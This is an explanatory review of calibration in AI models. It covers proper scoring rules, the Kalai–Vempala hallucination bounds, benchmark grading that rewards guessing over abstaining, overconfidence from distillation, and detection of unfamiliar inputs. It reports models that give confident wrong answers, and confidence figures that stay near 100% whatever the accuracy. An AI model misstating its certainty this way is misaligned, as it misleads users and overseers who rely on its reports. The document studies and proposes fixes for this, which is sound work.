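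Khaitan and colleagues point out that the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, so the study contains no information about its forecasts below 50%. This selection doesn't excuse the overconfidence, because calibration has to hold at each level of confidence. The model knew the field well enough to solve nine problems that had been open when it made its forecasts, but it often mistook a promising reduction of a problem for a nearly finished proof.

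One model in one branch of mathematics cannot establish a trend, and a weaker model might have been even more overconfident on the same list. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become better calibrated just by becoming more capable. A rule that let the model proceed whenever it estimated at least a 50% chance of success would have approved all 87 attempts, and 78 of them failed, though in this case the failures wasted only computing time.

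## How does training create calibration, and how does it destroy it?

Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration, so much of the difference probably comes from how developers train them. In pretraining, the first main stage, a language model learns to predict text, which rewards probabilities that match real frequencies. In post-training, the second, developers mostly reward right answers, and their usual methods either ignore the model's confidence or increase it.

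### Why predicting text rewards calibration

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that "The meeting is on" continues with "Monday" in 70% of cases and with "Tuesday" in the other 30%. If the model gives Monday a probability of $q$, its average loss is

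$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The slope, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.611. The loss is 0.693 at 50%, 0.765 at 90% and 1.389 at 99%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The Brier score is also proper, but accuracy isn't, because a model that ranks Monday first is right 70% of the time whether it gives Monday 51% or 99%.

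*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of this argument. If the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up a larger share of its output than of the training data, scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss. Training can make simple adjustments like this, so the two shares should be close in a well-trained model. This is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold and even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it.

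The early evidence fits the theory. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that a model's replies to questions about its own answers and its internal activations both help predict whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) shows that, on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was worse after reinforcement learning.

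But pretraining calibrates a model to its training text. If most of that text repeats a misconception, log loss rewards high confidence in the misconception. The incentive also applies to the probabilities of words, and does not ensure that a model will write down a sensible number when someone asks how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters to do this on questions that required it to combine several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. It got 39.7% right, with an expected calibration error of 0.53. (Calibration error in this section always means this plain average of the gaps.)

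### Why a calibrated text model states falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated pretrained model gets arbitrary facts wrong. These are facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

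The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a large share of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many questions will concern people the model has never read about. Text that mentions a birthday usually gives a date, and a calibrated model gives dates about as often as its training text does, so it gives dates for unknown people too. For each of them, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

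Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

$$f \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of responses that are false, $s$ is the share of training examples that contain the only statement of their fact, and $N$ is the number of training examples. $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. $\delta$ is the gap between the model's output and the training text at one probability threshold. If $s$ is 20%, $N$ is a billion and $\delta$ is zero, at least 18.9% of the model's responses must give a false birthday.

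The theorem assumes training data without errors, and errors in real data would probably cause more hallucinations. It implies little about facts that appear many times, such as capital cities. It also doesn't apply to a finished chatbot that has stopped imitating its training text. A model that declines to give birthdays it doesn't know has a large $\delta$, which removes the lower bound. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a general audience, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

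In the theorem, a "calibrated" model makes statements about as often as its training text does, so a model that admits ignorance more often counts as miscalibrated even if it is never overconfident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this unusual sense of the word when it concludes that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated. That conclusion doesn't conflict with the safety case. A model that gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 has the right confidence, and it misleads someone only if it picks a date and presents it as fact.

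### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages it. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, grade this way.

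Grading by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI's New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations* gives OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but deducting just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

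Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so answering beats the 0 points for "I don't know" only when confidence is above the stated threshold. The table shows the average score for answering at several confidence levels.

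| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t = 0$) | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A test's instructions must state the penalty for wrong answers. Otherwise, whether a cautious model outranks a bold one will depend mostly on which hidden penalty the examiner chose. If the prompt expresses the penalty as a confidence threshold for answering, a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can test for it by changing the threshold and checking the error rate each time, without asking the model for a probability.

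According to a summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treating "I don't know" like an error destroys calibration. Such grading explains why models guess, but not why they would lose calibration, because it ignores any confidence a model states alongside its guess. A model could answer, add "10% sure" and lose no points.

In practice, stated confidence does deteriorate. Damani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and its accuracy on the training task rose to 63.0%. Its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.50. At that accuracy, giving 100% confidence every time would produce exactly these figures. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

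After the training, the model's probabilities still held some information about which answers were right. When the researchers used the average probability of the words in the answer as the confidence, AUROC on the training task was 0.72. The probabilities were far too high, but they were usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Copying a teacher that has the answer

On-policy distillation, another popular method, raises confidence more directly. A "student" model writes an answer and learns to match a "teacher" model's probabilities for each word. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested versions in which the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a correct solution. With the solution available, the teacher can reasonably be almost certain. The student learns to express the same certainty, but it won't have the solution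 when people use it.

Distillation raised average confidence in all eight combinations of two small models, two tasks and two distillation methods. In one combination, average confidence reached 99.6% while accuracy was 67.6%. A right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6% before distillation, because nearly all the confidence scores were identical.

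Zhang and colleagues' study shows that distillation leaves severe overconfidence in place and can remove most of the differences in confidence between answers. The researchers describe overconfidence as getting worse, but the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight comparisons, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. The starting models had already been through post-training, and one of them had 90% confidence on chemistry questions while getting 31% right.

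### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

The cheapest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made a standard method with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

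Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples the model hasn't trained on. With two options and $T = 2$, a probability of 99% falls to 91%, and one of 90% falls to 75%. Changing $T$ doesn't affect which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

The method needs the model's raw scores and labelled data that resemble the cases the model will be used on. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often withhold the scores from customers who use a model over the internet. A similar correction works on confidence stated in words, but if the model states 100% confidence every time, the corrected figures are also identical and, as with forecaster B, don't show which answers are wrong.

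Another option is to put the scoring rule in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. They also asked for a confidence figure and added principles such as telling the truth. GPT-5 mini had been answering 97% of questions about obscure facts, and 53.3% of those answers were false. With the new prompt, it answered 56.4% of the questions, and 35.5% of those answers were false.

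These rates mean that wrong answers fell from about 52% of all questions to 20%, while right answers fell from 45% to 36%. Most users would welcome that exchange, but it would lower the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard by nine points. The model's self-assessment was still imperfect, because more than a third of the answers it gave were wrong. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence, so a calibrated model that followed this rule would have been wrong in fewer than 30% of its answers.

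### Repairs that change the training

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 when the model states 60%, but only 0.20 when it states 100%. The reward also rises with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing its most likely answer.

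Log loss would not work here, even though it produces calibration in pretraining. If it replaced the Brier term, the same answer with an honest 60% confidence would get an average reward of −0.07. A wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0, so the model would do better by answering wrong on purpose.

This reward is closely related to the grading rule of Kalai and colleagues. Their 2026 paper uses an equivalent version in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns $t$. Suppose that the examiner draws $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever $q$ is above $t$. Its average score is

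$$aq + \frac{1-q^2}{2} = \frac{1+R}{2}.$$

Training a model on exams with random, stated thresholds would therefore give it the same incentive as Damani and colleagues' training does.

Their method reduced calibration error on the training task from 0.37 under ordinary rewards to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other question sets, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and accuracy rose slightly. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first learned from written examples of uncertainty analysis had the best calibration but lost much of its accuracy on other subjects.

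Zhang and colleagues found a much larger drawback when they tested the same reward on other models. Their fix keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the teacher's confidence. The student attempts each question eight times and learns to state the share of correct attempts as its confidence. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B, chemistry | Qwen3-8B, tool use | Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | Olmo-3-7B, tool use |
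|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.5%, 0.169 | 65.7%, 0.304 | 59.7%, 0.353 | 68.4%, 0.286 |
| With the Brier term | 65.8%, 0.143 | 61.9%, 0.175 | 53.4%, 0.229 | 60.6%, 0.214 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.6%, 0.157 | 66.2%, 0.298 | 63.0%, 0.286 | 68.0%, 0.314 |
| Distillation with replaced confidence | 80.3%, 0.141 | 70.9%, 0.133 | 64.0%, 0.241 | 67.6%, 0.180 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 8.7 points, while replacing the confidence lowered it by at most 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so their result needs independent confirmation. But some loss is plausible. With a reward of $p^2$, raising a 10% chance of success by one percentage point adds only about a fifth as much reward as it would under ordinary grading, so training may do less to improve the model on hard questions, even though the best possible policy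 is the same.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their 8-billion-parameter model with 12 leading models on the chemistry questions, and report that its calibration rivals that of frontier models. With an error of 0.141, it beats nine of the 12 but not GPT-5.2 (0.106), GPT-5.4 (0.080) or Claude Opus 4.6 (0.027). However, the researchers acknowledge that their model had trained on this kind of question and the others had not. Ordinary distillation had already reduced its error to 0.157, which beat eight of the 12, so the new method moved it past one more model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

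A version trained only on tool use had an error of 0.358 on the chemistry questions, much higher than the best commercial models' errors. The study is good evidence that developers can improve calibration with modest resources on a task they train for, but not that a small model can match frontier models in general.

### Would developers supply calibration anyway?

If customers want calibrated models, companies have a reason to build them even without help from safety researchers. This work's origins in industry support that view. Most of the researchers behind the two papers by Kalai and colleagues worked at OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues work at Salesforce, which sells business software, and they propose using calibration to save money by having a small model answer the questions on which its confidence is high and pass the rest to a larger, more expensive one.

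Some companies already release models that state sensible levels of confidence. In the chemistry comparison, Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence and accuracy were both 83.8%. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it scored two points below o4-mini on SimpleQA, which suggests the company will accept a slightly lower score in exchange for far fewer errors.

Other evidence suggests that the market does not reliably produce well-calibrated models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracy on the chemistry questions, at 72.9% and 71.9%, but their calibration errors were 0.080 and 0.278. All four Gemini models in the comparison had an average confidence of at least 98%, although none got more than 72% right. If demand for calibration were strong, a company with Google's resources would probably not have left several products so overconfident.

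In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the commercial obstacle to abstention by having four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also answered fewer questions correctly, so a developer who adopted the method would score lower on any leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two days after that paper appeared. According to the website Live in the Future, the model got a record 57% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining nearly nine times out of ten, which is roughly 38 wrong answers per 100 questions asked. With one point deducted per error, GPT-5.5 would score about 19, while a model that got only 45 right and declined the rest would score 45.

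Both readings are partly right. Companies have an incentive to fix errors that customers notice, and this is easiest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They have less reason to improve calibration in rare situations, or where a confident mistake harms someone who isn't a customer.

Even a perfectly calibrated model needs a confidence threshold for answering, and the company chooses it. If customers dislike hearing "I don't know" more than they dislike occasional errors, the company will set the threshold low. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm an error causes, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

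## Can uncertainty estimates detect unfamiliar inputs?

A confidence threshold for answering protects people from errors on unfamiliar inputs only if the model's confidence drops on those inputs. In image classifiers it usually drops, and several methods make the drop larger. But the drop is least reliable for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, and good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee any drop.

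### What calibration on familiar data leaves out

Calibration is an average, so a few unfamiliar inputs hardly affect it, even if the model gets them all wrong. Suppose a classifier gives 95% confidence to each of 100,000 images. Of these, 99,900 show things it has learned to recognise, and it labels 95% of them correctly. The other 100 show things it has not learned to recognise, and it gets every one wrong. Overall it is right 94,905 times, or 94.9%, so its calibration error is about 0.1 percentage points and an auditor would call it well calibrated.

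They had no chance because the right label wasn't among the options. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, use the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. A blurred photo of a cow leaves real doubt about which animal it shows. A sharp photo of a screwdriver is a different problem, since both answers are wrong. They split the probability of an image $x$ with label $y$ in the training data into two factors:

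$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\cdot p(x)$$

Calibration concerns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, while familiarity depends on $p(x)$, how common such images are. A classifier can estimate $p(y \mid x)$ perfectly for cows and camels without having any information about $p(x)$. The least misleading output for the screwdriver would be 50% for each animal, but even that would not distinguish it from the blurred cow.

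### Calibration under distribution shift

Some unfamiliar inputs have a right answer among the options. A badly distorted photo of a dog still shows a dog, so we can check whether a classifier's confidence falls in step with its accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on clean photos and tested them on copies of the test set altered with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy fell as the distortion grew, and calibration got worse for every method they tried.

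The table gives the expected calibration error for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
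| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over many runs. An ensemble averages several networks that start training from different random settings. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Ensembles performed best when inputs were heavily distorted. Their size alone didn't explain this, because single networks of twice the usual width were no better calibrated than narrower ones.

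Ensembles didn't do better on every kind of data. In a test of predicting clicks on advertisements, the researchers simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the data's categories. The median calibration error was 0.097 with no correction and 0.100 with an ensemble. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, raised it slightly, to 0.113.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but the weakness of temperature scaling has little to do with size. Developers choose its single number using familiar data, which don't show how quickly accuracy will fall elsewhere. Ovadia and colleagues found more generally that better calibration on the ordinary test set usually didn't lead to better calibration under shift. A developer who compares two models on familiar data could therefore pick the one that is more overconfident in use.

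### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs get further from the training data. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The whole network is therefore made up of linear functions, each of which applies in its own region of possible inputs.

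Take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of each class $j$ is a straight line in $\alpha$ with some slope $s_j$ and constant $a_j$, and the class $k$ with the steepest slope pulls away from the others. Its probability is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{-\alpha(s_k-s_j)+a_j-a_k}}.$$

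As $\alpha$ grows, every exponential shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 100%. With two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by 2, confidence is 88% at $\alpha = 1$, 98% at $\alpha = 2$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 5$. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ halves the difference in slopes, so the network reaches the same confidence at twice the distance. The proof requires that no two classes have the same slope in the region, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.

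The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To test whether this limit matters in practice, the researchers scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The ordinary networks were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

The theorem is also limited to networks that are patchworks of linear functions. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from training examples, instead approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, aren't patchworks of linear functions, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

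Confidence did fall on real photos of unfamiliar subjects, but not by enough to separate them reliably from familiar ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photos of its ten categories and 80.0% on photos of house numbers, for which it had no label. The AUROC for separating the two sets was 0.85, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photos also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

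### Methods of detection

The simplest detector, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, flags an input if the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. According to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, such simple methods still match the best alternatives on many tests. Their weakness is that they measure doubt about the label rather than how unfamiliar the input is.

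Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so the classifier reasonably divides its probability among several labels. Li and colleagues found that several detectors based on class scores separated these familiar photos from photos of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the classifier was as confident about close-up photos of striped textures, which match no ImageNet category, as it was about familiar photos. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

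Another approach is to show the model examples of unfamiliar inputs during training, which Hendrycks and two colleagues called outlier exposure. The training loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\ell(f(x'),u)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the log loss, $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. Hein and colleagues used a related method with random noise as the outliers. For each noise image, their training program searched for a nearby version that the network was most confident about, and trained the network to be unsure about that one. The table shows the effect on the CIFAR-10 network. "Accepted" means the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

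| Unfamiliar images | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, noise training | Accepted, ordinary training | Accepted, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Photos of 100 other categories | 76.4% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0% |

Noise training solved the problem for noise and nearly solved it for house numbers, but made no difference for photos of other animals and objects. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra "anything else" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice. This supports Rudner and Toner's warning about "none of the above" options (Tim Rudner is also an author of the 2025 study).

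Training a model to be unsure about a wide range of outlier photos can also make it worse at recognising a familiar object in an unusual picture. When Li and colleagues used real photos as outliers, accuracy on altered versions of the familiar categories fell by more than 10%.

An ensemble offers a different signal, disagreement between its members. Suppose one network gives a photo 95% for "cat" and another gives it 95% for "dog". Their average is 50% for each, exactly as it would be if both networks had said 50%. A standard formula separates the two cases:

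$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{average within each network}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The total entropy is 1 bit in both cases. For the networks that contradict each other, 0.29 bits come from within the networks and 0.71 from their disagreement. For the pair that both output 50%, disagreement is zero. Disagreement is a sign of missing knowledge that more data could supply, whereas two networks that agree on 50% may have been given a blurred photo.

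Li and colleagues object that disagreement between the networks disappears as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, all the networks would settle on the same function and so agree on unfamiliar inputs too. In their demonstration, a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. But they varied only the classifier's final layer, and Ovadia and colleagues had found that last-layer methods often did worse than no correction. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that ensembles of complete networks also get worse with more data.

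The last main approach ignores the class probabilities and looks at the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before it scores the classes. A common version measures how far an input's features $e(x)$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary among familiar images, so a difference counts for more in a direction where those images vary little. Measuring distance avoids a forced choice between classes, since a screwdriver can be far from both cows and camels.

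Distance in feature space can detect the screwdriver only if the network has learned features that make it look different. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The network gave dogs almost the same features as cats because its task didn't require telling them apart, and the AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537. Even when a network has learned useful features, irrelevant ones can obscure them. Restricting the distance to the most informative directions raised AUROC by over 10 points on average, but finding these directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set made detection of other sets worse.

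### Is detection a by-product of accuracy?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that more accurate classifiers also tended to be better at detecting new categories. They trained networks on some of the categories in a dataset and measured how well the networks separated photos of those categories from photos of the rest. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC, the measure of separation, was 0.95. If this trend holds, ordinary progress in classification will improve detection without help from safety researchers.

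That correlation partly reflects differences between the pooled datasets, which range from handwritten digits to photos of many kinds of object. A hard dataset lowers both accuracy and AUROC. The ImageNet results are more informative because every model was tested on the same images. There, the correlation was 0.88 for new categories that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that did not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

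Vaze and colleagues also applied the trend by training a plain classifier for longer and on more varied versions of its images. They scored inputs by the classifier's highest raw class score and beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. This strongly supports the capability reading, since a company that only wanted higher accuracy would have made the same training changes.

Their explanation of the trend is less convincing. They argue that a classifier trained on unlimited data with a proper scoring rule would be perfectly calibrated. A more accurate classifier should therefore be better calibrated, they reason, which would make its low confidence a better sign of novelty. But Ren and colleagues found little link between accuracy and calibration among vision models, and calibration on known categories doesn't determine how a classifier behaves on unknown ones. More likely,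 a classifier needs detailed features to distinguish many similar categories, and those features also help it separate new categories from known ones.

Hendrycks and Mazeika report a similar trend on ImageNet, but some methods detect more anomalies than others at the same accuracy. They count only the gain beyond the trend as safety progress. The noise training of Hein and colleagues meets that standard because it raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981, while the classification error moved only from 8.9% to 8.4%. Ensembles are a less clear case because they were also the most accurate method under shift. A company might therefore adopt them for performance alone, although running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one.

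Larger models haven't closed the gap either. Li and colleagues estimated the best detection that a network's features allow by training a classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. On their hardest set of new categories, this estimate was more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC even for a large model pretrained on internet-scale data, and practical detectors did worse. The researchers tried only linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might find differences that theirs missed, so they go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible. But their comparison of models of many sizes does show that detection of similar categories improves very slowly with scale.

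It is also getting harder to tell whether a category is new to a model. One network in the study by Vaze and colleagues did not follow the trend, and it had already been trained on some of the supposedly unseen categories. A model pretrained on much of the internet may do well on a detection benchmark for the same reason, without being any better at detecting categories that are new to it.

### What familiar data cannot teach

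Li and colleagues' main claim is that these failures have a common cause. The detectors measure whether the label is in doubt or the features are unusual, rather than whether the input comes from a different source. They argue that directly estimating how common each input is in the training data doesn't solve this in general, because the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$, and the estimate gives only the denominator.

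They illustrate this with single numbers as inputs. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A rule that flags only large numbers reaches 0.92, even though it misses very low numbers, which are also rare in the familiar data. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, that rule's AUROC would be 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. Choosing the better rule requires knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs, which isn't available in an unforeseen situation.

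Theorists have made this point precise. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, write a detector's total error rate as

$$R = (1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}+\alpha R_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of familiar inputs the detector rejects, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. We can estimate only $R_{\text{in}}$ from training data. Detection is learnable if a method can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error given enough familiar examples, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

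Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even under strict assumptions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that a demanding condition applies in one setting, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Detection is learnable there only if the method can choose among all possible rules, except possibly the one that rejects every input.

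Garov and Chaudhuri proved that even a method free to use any rule can't always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. However many familiar examples it has seen, there are gaps between them, and the examples are equally consistent with inputs in those gaps being familiar or unfamiliar. But if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, a detector can accept only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. It will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as it sees more examples.

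This can take an enormous number of examples. If each feature of an input needs ten examples to cover its range at that distance, three features take 1,000 examples and ten take 10 billion. Image networks commonly use hundreds of features. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds without any assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, but they describe the worst case, so useful detectors are still possible. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case.

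Whether Li and colleagues are right that detectors answer the wrong question depends on what the alarm is for. A scan from a new hospital comes from a different source, but if the model reads it correctly, an alarm only wastes a doctor's time. They acknowledge that for such changes it is often better for a model to keep working than to raise a flag. An overseer mostly wants to know whether the answer is likely to be wrong, and doubt about the label is relevant to that. If a novelty detector flags a familiar photo because it has several objects in it, that is a false alarm, but the photo may still deserve a second look. By this standard, the serious failures of class probability are the confident errors, such as those on stripes and house numbers.

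### Language models and new questions

Language models also make confident errors of this kind. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other datasets. One uses the same three labels, so high confidence there may often have been justified. The other pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer, which is a different task.

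Because a chatbot isn't restricted to a fixed list of labels, it can give "I don't know" as an acceptable response to any question. This helps only if the model does so at the right time. When Zong and colleagues rewarded abstention, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers about obscure facts fell by far more than its right ones. So the model could at least partly recognise unfamiliar topics, and some of its earlier errors came from a habit of answering anyway.

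Open research problems are a harder test because no training text contains the solution. As with the image results, the forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra were somewhat informative about which conjectures the model would solve, but much too high overall.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. The table shows the results for 100,000 inputs.

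| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are genuine. If one input in ten were unfamiliar, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so a paper can report an excellent AUROC for a detector whose alarms are nearly all false in use.

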